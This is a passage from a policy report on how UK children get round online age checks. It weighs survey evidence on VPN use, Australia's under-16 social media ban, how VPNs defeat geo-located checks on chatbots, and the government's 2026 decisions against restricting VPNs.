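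Other experts worried that respondents might not answer honestly. Oli Buckley of Loughborough University compared the survey to asking a driver to confess to speeding with a police officer in the car. Hertog agreed that the true rate could be higher. Some teenagers may instead exaggerate, because they want to boast about getting past a barrier. Hertog also criticised BMG for not weighting the sample by ethnicity, because face scans work less well for some ethnic groups.

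### Other surveys of bypassing

Internet Matters found a similar overall rate, with 32 per cent of children saying they had bypassed an age check. 13 per cent had used a false date of birth and 9 per cent somebody else's account. The 13 per cent matches the figure in BMG's tables, which is some evidence that both surveys measured the same behaviour.

In Ofcom's tracking survey of children aged 8 to 17, only 5 per cent said they had bypassed an age gate, though 16 per cent believed they could, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*. The figure may be so far below BMG's 39 per cent partly because Ofcom was tracking children's experience of being asked to verify their age, and many may not think of a tick box as verification. The sample also included 8- to 10-year-olds. In its July report, Ofcom concluded that circumvention "appears low",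 but warned that children may not admit to it. That conclusion is compatible with BMG's figure if children often get past weak checks but seldom get past strong ones.

Strong checks have spread quickly. Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. But almost half of the pornography sites that children visited had no age check, and some sites without checks had gained visitors. Children could find these sites through ordinary search engines.

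Two other Ofcom projects looked at what children do online rather than what they admit to. For Ofcom's *Children’s passive online measurement pornography services report*, researchers recorded the online activity of 8- to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026, although families who agree to monitoring may not be typical. Ofcom also used to estimate how many children had online profiles with a false age, the most common way round an age check. It has cancelled that series because its method no longer works under the new child protection rules, according to the notice for *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*.

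The Gambling Commission, which regulates betting in Great Britain, used an indirect question to estimate how many children use a VPN to gamble. The polling company Yonder surveyed 1,020 children aged 11 to 17 between 30 April and 5 May 2026, in two groups. One group saw a list of behaviours, and the other saw the same list plus using a VPN to gamble. Each child gave only the number of items that applied, so nobody had to admit to any particular one. If the first group averaged 2.00 items and the second 2.13, the extra item must account for the difference, which implies that 13 per cent of children use a VPN to gamble.

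Yonder's estimate was 13 per cent, rising to 19 per cent at 16 and 17. But the survey asked children what they thought other people their age had done, not what they had done themselves. The estimate is also imprecise. If the groups were equal in size and the answers had a standard deviation of one item, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. The method would be valuable for measuring circumvention if it asked a much larger sample of children about themselves.

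### How many children use VPNs?

Estimates of children's VPN use range from 8 per cent to more than a quarter. The lowest comes from a survey by the online safety charity Internet Matters, described in *New data shows no rise in children’s VPN use* (Freeman-Tayler, 2025). Childnet, another online safety charity, gives a figure in between in *Young people’s use of VPNs* (2025). So does an industry-funded YouGov poll, published in the VPN Trust Initiative's *New YouGov research finds VPNs are not widely used by children*.

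| Survey | Children | Used a VPN in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Matters | 1,000 aged 9–17, October–November 2025 | Past 12 months | 8% |
| YouGov for the VPN Trust Initiative | 2,558 aged 11–17 | Past 12 months | 14% |
| Childnet | 2,018 aged 8–17, November 2025 | Lifetime | 21% |
| BMG Research | 2,299 aged 11–17, May 2026 | Past 3 months | 22% |
| BMG Research | Same survey | Lifetime | 26% |
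| Ofcom | Aged 11–17, reported March 2026 | Past 6 months | 25% |
| Ofcom | Same research | Lifetime | 29% |

The difference in time periods explains only a little of this. BMG asked about VPN use in the past three months and YouGov about the past twelve, so BMG's figure should be lower, but it is 22 per cent to YouGov's 14. Age doesn't explain the gap either. Internet Matters included 9- and 10-year-olds, but even among its 15- to 17-year-olds only 11 per cent had used a VPN in the past year.

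The wording of the questions probably matters more. In BMG's survey, 18 per cent of VPN users relied on one that was already set up at home, and such a child might answer yes or no depending on how the question is worded. Another 4 per cent of the children surveyed said they had changed their apparent location to get past a check, but had not mentioned using a VPN earlier. Counting them as users would raise the share who have ever used a VPN from 26 to about 30 per cent.

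Ali's counts from BMG's survey imply that about 26 per cent of the 16- and 17-year-olds who took it directly had used a VPN, compared with roughly 33 per cent of those whose parents had answered first. These figures don't support the idea that children are less willing to admit to using a VPN when a parent is in the room, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Teenagers also have little reason to hide a VPN from a parent who pays for it, and YouGov found that a parent or carer paid for 87 per cent of children's paid VPNs.

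The sponsors' interests may also have biased the estimates. The VPN Trust Initiative represents companies that would lose customers under an age limit, and DSIT was considering restrictions when it commissioned BMG. But the lowest estimate came from Internet Matters, which doesn't sell VPNs, so sponsorship can't explain the whole range. Differences in panels and question wording are more likely causes. Because Ofcom's and BMG's estimates are close, about a quarter is the best available estimate for 11- to 17-year-olds.

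The surveys agree more closely on why children use VPNs. Privacy is the most common reason in all of them except Ofcom's, whose published summaries include no breakdown of reasons. The share of all children who had used a VPN to reach material meant for older people was 1.4 per cent in the YouGov poll, about 2 per cent in Childnet's survey, 3 per cent in Ofcom's and 7 per cent in BMG's. Other children use VPNs to get round parental controls or blocks on school Wi-Fi, and 16 per cent of VPN users in Childnet's survey had done each (Cawthorne, 2025, *New research from Childnet shows that the ‘surge’ in VPN use*).

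### The rise in VPN use after July 2025

When age checks became compulsory on pornography sites in late July 2025, the number of people in the UK using VPN apps each day doubled to about 1.5 million. It fell to 900,000 by November, still above the earlier level. Many people took the rise as proof that children were dodging the checks.

Ofcom has not drawn that conclusion, because its figures can't support it. They come from Apptopia, which tracks mobile app use, according to TechRadar's *Ofcom weighs "further action" on VPNs following Online Safety Act*. The Independent noted that they don't show whether the new users were children or adults. Adults had an obvious motive, since many would rather not show a pornography site their face or passport. Ofcom said it needed more information before deciding whether to act.

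Internet Matters and Childnet both went further and said that children were not behind the rise, but their evidence is weaker than their headlines imply. Internet Matters found no statistically significant change in two years, but a survey of 1,000 children could easily miss a rise of two percentage points, which would be well over 100,000 children.

Childnet argues that hardly more child VPN users had started in the last three months (23 per cent) than a year ago (21 per cent). But three months was the shortest period among the answers, so fewer children should have chosen it if they had been taking up VPNs at a steady rate. The survey also ran from 1 to 12 November, so "the last three months" began in August and missed the first days of the surge. Childnet's own full report describes a significant increase in children starting within the past year.

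Children probably made up some of the new users, and may be a large share of all users if the answers to BMG's survey are accurate. Among children who had used a VPN, 34 per cent said they used one daily or almost daily. Scaled to the UK's roughly 5.6 million 11- to 17-year-olds, that is about half a million children, more than half the number of daily users of all ages that Ofcom counted in November. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because children also use VPNs on laptops and home networks. But the high proportion may also mean that some children in the survey overstated how often they use one.

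### Australia's ban on social media accounts

Australia offers the only large test so far of an age limit of 16. Since 10 December 2025, major social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The law doesn't punish children who keep an account or parents who help them.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before Australia's ban to March and April 2026. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. About seven in ten children with an account before the ban still had one afterwards. Use fell less, from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent, partly because children can use YouTube and some other services without logging in.

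eSafety asked the children who still had accounts how they had kept them, and they could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of children who still had an account |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| Another method, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
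| A parent helped | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing the old one | 8.5% |
| A VPN | 7.4% |

Half of these children had at least one account that nobody had challenged. The VPN users made up about 3 per cent of all the children in the study. eSafety suggests that workarounds were uncommon because children had little need for them, so Australia's low VPN figure may rise if platforms there start to check properly.

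*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) surveyed 408 adolescents before and after the ban. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Between 15 and 19 per cent, depending on age group, had used a fake account, and 2 to 3 per cent had used a VPN or a proxy server, which also relays a connection.

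The researchers also compared daily social media use among children just under 16, who were subject to the ban, with use among otherwise similar children just over 16, who were not. They found no clear difference, but the result is very uncertain because only 87 adolescents were close enough to their 16th birthday to be compared. The margin of error ran from a fall of 92 percentage points to a rise of 83, so the ban could have had a large effect in either direction. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, Woodward says research shows a simple ban to be ineffective, but this study doesn't support so broad a claim. It provides much stronger evidence of poor enforcement than of what a well-enforced ban would do.

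Neither study suggests that children turned to chatbots instead. eSafety found no significant change in how often they used AI chatbots and companions. In the BMJ study, more adolescents reported a drop than a rise in the time they spent with AI companions since the ban.

Britain plans to require stronger checks than most Australian platforms used in those first months, so fewer accounts should go unchecked. Griffiths told the government in June that Ofcom would examine whether children are moving to other services in a report during the first year of the British social media ban.

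### Which routes matter for chatbots

None of these surveys gives a separate figure for children who get round age checks on chatbots. Not all the methods they describe would apply to chatbots, because chatbots and social networks require different things of their users.

A false birth date works only where the company takes the user's word for it. Companies still commonly do this for the minimum age of 13 that most chatbots set, but a false date shouldn't get a child into a sexual chatbot once the law requires proof that the user is 18. Children need fake documents or disguises only to get past stronger checks. Few use them now, though more may try when a false birth date no longer works.

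Borrowed accounts are a bigger problem. If a father has proved his age to a chatbot company and stays logged in on the family tablet, his 13-year-old can use the adult version without facing an age check. A borrowed social media account is a poor substitute for a child's own because it comes with somebody else's friends, but a chatbot works just as well on someone else's login. The main drawback is that the account's owner may be able to read the conversation, which might deter a child with a secret to confide but not one who wants to avoid a compulsory break.

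Switching to another service is probably the most important way round age checks on companion chatbots. A teenager who changes companion apps loses only one character and can soon make another. Leaving Instagram for an obscure rival is harder because it means losing touch with friends. The pornography figures show how users can switch when some sites check ages and many others don't.

VPNs are less useful for getting round age checks on chatbots that require an account, if the company records the result of the check on the account and applies it wherever the user appears to be. They are more useful when people can use a chatbot without logging in, because the company may have only the visitor's apparent location to determine whether British rules apply. They are also more useful for reaching foreign companion services that respond to British law by blocking visitors from the UK.

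## Should VPNs be restricted to stop children avoiding the rules?

A legal age limit on VPNs would make every adult who wanted one prove their age, to stop a workaround that few children now use. The government rejected the idea in July 2026 and told online services to deal with the problem themselves. For chatbots this is probably the right choice, because a VPN does little to help a child get past a company that checks the age of every account, wherever the user seems to be. That could change if many children start using VPNs once a false birthday no longer works, and ministers have kept the option open.

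### How a VPN gets past an age check

Every connection to the internet has an IP address, a number that tells other computers where to send data. Companies look up the number in a database to estimate which country a visitor is in. When a girl in Leeds turns on a VPN, her phone encrypts its traffic and sends it to a server in Oslo, which passes it on. The chatbot company sees the Oslo address, so if it asks only British visitors for proof of age, it won't ask her.

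The VPN helps her only by changing her apparent location. It doesn't change the birthday on her account, make her look older to a camera or delete the record of a check she failed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025) describes the weakness as one of "geo-located age checks", which a service applies according to where the visitor appears to be.

| How the chatbot company applies the rule | What a British child gains from a VPN |
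|---|---|
| No account needed, and a check only for British addresses | The adult version, with no check |
| Account needed, with the country taken from the address at sign-up | Nothing on an old account, but a new one opened through the VPN escapes the check |
| Proof of age from every user in the world who wants adult features | Nothing |
| Age predicted from behaviour on every account in the world | Very little, because her behaviour is the same |
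| All British visitors blocked | The whole service, with no check |

A company that uses the second arrangement can strengthen it by checking an account's whole history. A child who forgets to turn on the VPN once, or whose phone drops the connection, will show up with a British IP address. If the company then permanently treats the account as British, she has to start again with a new one. She loses more by starting again on a companion chatbot that remembers her than on a homework assistant.

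Checking every user's age worldwide stops children from using a VPN to avoid the check, but it imposes a British rule on adults in Norway and Brazil. A company might accept that for sexual features, since Australia already requires age checks for some of the same material. It would be much less willing to check every user before answering an ordinary question. So a narrow rule about sexual chatbots is harder to evade with a VPN than a ban on all chatbots for under-16s would be.

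A VPN helps a child most when a foreign companion site blocks British visitors and therefore doesn't check ages. Phone apps are slightly harder to get this way because a VPN doesn't usually change the country of an app store account. An app withdrawn from the British store stays unavailable until the child changes that setting too.

Common standards would also help. In *New age assurance requirements*, the Internet Watch Foundation responded to the 2025 surge in VPN downloads by calling on governments to jointly introduce standardised, enforceable age checks. If Norway had the same rule as Britain, the girl in Leeds would face the same check if she connected through Oslo. But large VPN companies have servers in dozens of countries, so she could still avoid the check by connecting through a country without the rule.

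### Can a chatbot company detect a VPN?

Websites usually detect VPNs by checking visitors' IP addresses against a list of those known to belong to VPN companies. These addresses often belong to data centres, and each produces far more traffic than a household would because many customers share a server. Specialist firms compile and sell the lists. The lists miss new servers and VPNs that route traffic through ordinary home connections. They also flag people who aren't hiding anything, such as employees whose company sends all its traffic through one office.

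Netflix uses lists of VPN addresses to enforce its film licences. In 2021 it began blocking home internet addresses that VPN companies were using, and some customers who were not using a VPN lost access to much of the catalogue.

Even a perfect list would identify only VPN connections, and most people who use a VPN are not British children. Suppose that 10,000 visitors to a chatbot appear to be in the Netherlands, and that 500 of them are using a VPN, including ten British children. If the list correctly flags 90 per cent of VPN connections and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will flag 450 VPN users and 95 other visitors. Nine of those 545 people, or about one in sixty, would be British children. These numbers are invented, but the proportion would be low under any realistic assumptions.

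How the company treats flagged users therefore matters more than the accuracy of the list. Blocking them all would turn away 536 people to stop nine. The flagged adults would lose little if the company instead gave everyone on the list the children's version until they proved their age. The present plans allow this, but a ban would not.

The second method is to look for signals that contradict the address. A visitor may appear to be in Oslo but have a British phone number, a British bank card, a phone set to London time and an account that logged in from Leeds last week. Australia's regulator, eSafety, expects social media companies to use such evidence to find under-16s who pretend to be abroad. Several signals together are much better than one, but a British adult who has moved to Norway could produce most of them. A careful child can leave fewer signals by using a chatbot in a web browser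 without an account and picking a server in Dublin, because the company then has no phone number or card to check and the time zone matches.

Chatbot companies could also use conversations to infer where users are. Someone whose VPN places them in Norway but who asks about GCSE coursework is probably in Britain. This would catch some children whom the other methods miss, but it means examining what people write to work out where they live, which VPN users in particular have tried to avoid.

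The UK Government accepted in July that detecting and preventing VPN use was "technically challenging". It didn't suggest how many errors would be acceptable, and Ofcom can't enforce anything until that is settled. A company that must stop nearly all British children will wrongly flag many foreigners, while one that need only take reasonable steps might just buy a list of known VPN addresses.

According to Mishcon de Reya, providers must already consider the risk of circumvention when they assess whether children can access their service. Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025) records Lord Leong telling peers in September 2025 that services which promote VPNs as a way past age checks could face enforcement action. This could affect chatbots in an unusual way, since a child can ask one how to get past its own age check.

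### Age checks by VPN companies

The most direct restriction would require VPN companies to check their customers' ages, using the same methods as other services. It would cover every website, including small foreign companion sites that Ofcom can't reach. A 14-year-old who wanted a VPN would have to borrow an adult's account or find a provider that ignored the law.

Most of the burden would fall on adults, as Big Brother Watch had warned in February. The Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR, 2026), a British think tank, made the same point about all "hard" age checks in its consultation response. Proving one's age is a nuisance for most products, but for a VPN it partly defeats the purpose, because many customers want one so that fewer companies know who they are. A token that confirms only that the user is over 18 would reduce the harm. But people with the most to fear, such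 as a woman hiding from a violent husband, would have to trust that the system worked as promised.

Restricting children's access to VPNs would affect many who were not using them to break any rule. In BMG's survey for the government, nearly three-quarters of the children who had used a VPN had never used one to reach material meant for older people.

If VPNs were restricted, some children would move to worse providers, as many respondents told the government. In December 2025, the security company Koi found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension with more than six million users, had been collecting its users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. A child who used a similar extension to avoid an age check on a companion chatbot could expose their private conversations to a data broker.

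Enforcement would also be uneven. Some of the biggest VPN companies are registered in places such as Panama and the British Virgin Islands. They might well comply to keep their British customers, but an anonymous free service has little reason to. A technically minded teenager can also bypass VPN companies by renting a server abroad for a few pounds a month and running a private VPN on it.

### Card checks and parental permission

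Whether a card check is milder than an age check depends on which cards the law accepts. If it accepted debit cards, many teenagers would pass. If it accepted only credit cards, adults without one would need another way to prove their age, and the check would in effect be an age limit.

A card also doesn't identify the person using the VPN. One subscription usually covers several devices, and parents already pay for most of the paid VPNs that children use, so those children would notice no change. The check would affect free VPNs most, because they don't currently ask for a card. That may be useful, since free services are the easiest for a child to get without help and include some of the least trustworthy, but it would also make VPNs harder to get for adults who can't afford to pay.

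Parental permission fits family life better, but a VPN company must know which customers are children before it can ask their parents. Children will lie if the company takes customers' word for their age, and checking everyone properly would bring back the burden on adults.

Phones could restrict children's use of VPNs without a new check on adults. Apple and Google both let parents set up a child's account and approve the apps the child downloads, and VPN apps could always require approval on those accounts. The measure would reach only children whose parents had set up the controls, who are probably not the ones most at risk. It would also let a controlling or abusive parent block a tool that might protect the child. Some respondents to the consultation warned about what restrictions of any kind would mean for LGBT+ young people and those living with domestic abuse.

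### App stores and network blocking

A wider app-store limit would hide VPN apps from every child's account. It would cost VPN companies little and be easy to apply, since two stores dominate on phones. But app stores mostly rely on the age that users type in, so children could often avoid the limit by entering a false birthday, as they can with other age limits. It also wouldn't cover laptops, browser extensions or VPNs already on the family's devices. Android users can install apps from outside Google's store, though this takes more effort and exposes them to fake ones.

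Network blocking would make broadband and mobile companies responsible for stopping VPN use. They could block the addresses of known VPN servers, or inspect traffic for patterns typical of a VPN connection. VPN companies respond by changing addresses and disguising their traffic as ordinary web browsing. The network company can't tell who is using a device, so blocking VPNs on a household's connection stops parents as well as children. It might also cut off a parent who connects to an employer's network from home.

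The *VPN Support Open Letter* (2026) from the VPN Trust Initiative, the industry's trade body, calls reliable blocking "technically unfeasible". That is fair if "reliable" means nearly complete. China and Russia do stop many people from using VPNs, but they also disrupt a lot of legitimate traffic and inspect traffic to a degree that Britain never has. Blocking makes more sense on a school's own network, where the school knows that nearly all the users are children.

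| Measure | Children it would stop | Who else it would affect | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks by VPN companies | Most who want a mainstream VPN | Every adult customer | An adult's account, or a provider that ignores the law |
| Credit card check | Those using free VPNs alone | Adults without a credit card | A parent's subscription |
| Parental permission through the phone | Those with a supervised account | Children whose parents are a danger to them | A laptop or an adult's account |
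| App-store limit | Those who gave their real age | Few adults | A false birthday or a browser extension |
| Network blocking | Many, for a time | Whole households and people working at home | Disguised traffic |
| Detection by the chatbot company | Those on known servers or with conflicting signals | Foreign users and adults with VPNs | A new server, without an account |

Detection is the only one of these measures that leaves VPNs available for other uses, and the only one that puts the burden on the company whose product prompted the rule. But it works only if the company is willing to look, and a foreign company that wants British teenagers on its companion site will not be.

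### The arguments over restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that if Parliament decides a 13-year-old shouldn't use a sexual chatbot, it makes little sense to leave a free tool in the app store that lets the child get around the ban. They also argue that checking each service separately means Ofcom has to police thousands of sites, while far fewer companies provide VPNs.

The Open Rights Group's *Briefing* replies that age checks are meant to be a barrier and don't have to stop every older teenager. It says the checks mainly protect 6- to 12-year-olds, and argues that few of them will install, configure and pay for a VPN without an adult. This argument is fairly convincing for young children and pornography. It is less convincing for a limit of 16, which also covers 13- to 15-year-olds, and it overlooks free VPNs that take a minute to install.

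*VPNs and the Online Safety Act* (Baker, 2025) quotes Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and longtime campaigner for children's online safety, comparing a child who uses a VPN to a grounded child who climbs out of the window. Most parents wouldn't give up on grounding because of that, but they might lock the window if the child did it every night. By this comparison, whether to restrict VPNs depends on how often children use them to avoid the rules.

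The current evidence favours the VPN companies. The VPN Trust Initiative's letter relies on the Ofcom and Australian surveys, which found that few children use a VPN to get round age limits. But those surveys cover a period when children could often pass age checks by entering a false birthday. If strong checks prevent that, the children who lied will look for another way, and a VPN is an obvious option. Low use today is a good reason to wait for better evidence, but it doesn't reliably predict how many children will use VPNs in 2028.

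The rise in VPN use after July 2025 doesn't settle whether VPNs should be restricted either. The Internet Society, which campaigns for an open internet, puts the increase at up to 1,400 per cent in its *Briefing Online Safety Act* (2025) and says most recent users were adults. The 1,400 per cent figure resembles the rise in new sign-ups that one company, Proton, reported just after the checks began, whereas Ofcom's count of daily users only doubled. The claim about adults is plausible, but the Internet Watch Foundation noted that there was little evidence about the ages of people downloading VPNs.

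The NSPCC sides with the industry in opposing a ban. It told the government that VPNs help children to protect their personal information, and that a ban would remove this protection "without making children meaningfully safer". The charity does not sell VPNs and wants tougher rules for platforms, so its opposition carries more weight than a trade body's. However, a VPN hides a child's location from websites but shows the VPN company which sites the child visits, so how much privacy it gives depends on who runs it. The NSPCC's argument is therefore stronger for good VPNs than for whichever one a child finds first in a search.

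techUK objected to steering children away from lawful security software that does no harm itself. Taken as a general principle this proves too much. Shops can't sell kitchen knives to under-18s, although nearly everyone uses them for cooking. But showing a shopkeeper ID doesn't make the knife any less sharp, whereas showing ID to a VPN company takes away some of what the customer is paying for. The cost to adults is a better argument than the innocence of the tool.

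Kape Technologies, which owns ExpressVPN and several of its rivals, made that argument in its submission. It said that checking everyone would impose heavy compliance costs, affect millions of legitimate adult users and create new security weaknesses. Kape has reason to stress the costs because it would have to pay them, but a store of identity documents belonging to people who wanted privacy would be an attractive target.

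The VPN Trust Initiative, a trade body, went further in its *UK Government Consultation Growing up in the online world Submission Draft* (2026), asking ministers to consider fully exempting services from age restrictions if their primary purpose is cybersecurity, privacy, education or network infrastructure. This would protect ordinary VPNs, but it could also protect a company that calls its app a privacy tool while advertising it to teenagers as a way past age checks. Any exemption ought to depend on how a company markets its product as well as on what the product does.

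### From the Children's Commissioner to the Lords vote

Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, put VPNs on the political agenda in August 2025, weeks after age checks became compulsory on pornography sites. She called VPNs a loophole and wanted their providers to check customers' ages. Her office represents children's interests, and her call gave the idea a respectability it had lacked when only a few MPs supported it.

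Ministers would not say during the autumn whether they would restrict VPNs. LBC reported in October that Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, had told peers there were "no current plans" to ban them but that "nothing is off the table". She also said there was limited evidence on children's use of VPNs. In a written answer on 7 November, Kanishka Narayan, then a minister in the same department, said that officials were monitoring circumvention and that Ofcom had seen use of VPN apps fall from its initial peak, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Children* (2025) records that by 4 December the government was inviting more evidence and promising that any intervention would be proportionate.

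MPs from several parties were less patient. Tom's Guide's *'Comply with the law'* reports that they asked for more pressure on VPN companies, including age checks, while debating a petition to repeal the Online Safety Act. More than 550,000 people had signed the petition, so Parliament had to consider it for debate.

On 21 January 2026, the Lords voted by 207 to 159 to add a clause to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would have given ministers 12 months to stop companies from supplying VPNs to children in the UK. Lord Nash, who also led the campaign for a social media ban, supported the clause. It set the age limit at 18, two years above the limit for social media, so a 17-year-old could have lost a VPN while keeping an Instagram account.

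The Commons removed the clause on 9 March. Starmer had promised in February to consult on children's use of VPNs, and the government preferred to take a general power and decide afterwards. That power, section 214A, could probably support an age limit on VPNs without a new Act. FIPR worried in May that the discretion might extend to companies that run the networks.

The Southport Inquiry, set up after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in July 2024, added to the pressure with a recommendation on VPNs. The case explains why the authorities care about what young people can do online unobserved. But it is little help in deciding where to set an age limit, because the attacker was 17 at the time and a limit at 16 would by then have stopped applying to him.

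### The July decision

On 15 July the government announced that it would "not ban or age-gate VPNs". Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said in a written statement that VPNs have legitimate uses for privacy and security. Stan (2026), in *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan*, attributes the change to BMG's survey finding that children mostly use VPNs for privacy.

Besides the survey, the government cited the burden on adults and businesses, the risk that children would turn to worse providers, and the answers to its consultation. Those answers were less decisive than ministers implied. When asked what the government should prioritise to reduce circumvention, 38 per cent of respondents chose more education for children and 34 per cent chose restricting children's access to VPNs. A four-point gap among people who volunteered their views is weak evidence against restriction. Of the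 parents who answered a separate version of the consultation, 59 per cent expected children to try to get round the social media limit.

Ministers put the main duty on the services that children want to reach. Services covered by the new rules will have to take "robust steps" to prevent, detect and respond to circumvention by underage children. The government asked Ofcom to research what those steps should be, including how services can detect VPN traffic and stop children from using VPNs to avoid safeguards. It gave no date for the research. The December regulations for social media came first, so chatbot companies should be able to see what Ofcom expects of Instagram before they face their own rules.

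The government also promised guidance for parents on how VPNs work in a household. If a family sets the VPN on its router to the Netherlands, every device in the house may appear to be there, and a child can lose British protections without trying to avoid them. A parent who knows this can choose a British server, which still encrypts the connection but leaves the age checks in place.

Finally, ministers called on VPN companies to make their products safer and "less accessible to children without parental consent", but imposed no legal duty to do so. The companies had just avoided an age limit, so they had some reason to cooperate, if only to prevent another attempt to impose one.

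The government set two conditions for going further, neither with a numerical threshold. Circumvention must be "becoming a significant problem", and the industry must be failing to tackle it adequately. Ministers promised an update, with next steps, within a year of the social media restrictions coming into force. If those restrictions start on 26 May 2027 as planned, the update is due by late May 2028. If the chatbot rules begin around the end of 2027, there will be only a few months of evidence about them by then.

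The conditions also refer to circumvention in general, not to VPNs specifically. If Ofcom found in 2028 that a quarter of under-16s still used banned services, mostly on their parents' accounts, both conditions would be met, but restricting VPNs would do almost nothing about it. To justify an age limit on VPNs, the government would need to know how many children use one to get past strong checks, how many of them would stop if they lost it, and whether services had already tried to detect them. A survey could supply the first figure if it asked about each type of check separately, which BMG's didn't. Companies have much of the other information because they can see how many new accounts are opened from VPN addresses in the weeks after a check begins.

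### The November evidence to the Lords

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee is holding an inquiry into whether the Online Safety Act has begun to make services safer, and what further action is needed. It heard from Big Brother Watch, among others, on 10 November. In written evidence that the committee published on 24 November, the government again ruled out age restrictions on VPNs, but said it was exploring card checks and parental authorisation.

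The two positions are compatible only if the new measures stay voluntary or narrow. Requiring a credit card to get any VPN would be an age restriction, even if ministers called it something else. Adults would not be restricted if parental approval were required only on phones that a parent has already registered to a child, or if VPN companies promised to offer family plans that let a parent fix the child's location to Britain.

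The July response had already asked VPN companies to involve parents, so the idea is less of a reversal than it may look. The government is now considering two methods, parental approval through the phone and a card check. Parental approval is the better one to try first. It wouldn't inconvenience adults, and it suits the many families in which a parent installs or pays for the VPN. A card check would mostly inconvenience people who use free services, and it wouldn't stop a teenager from using the family subscription.
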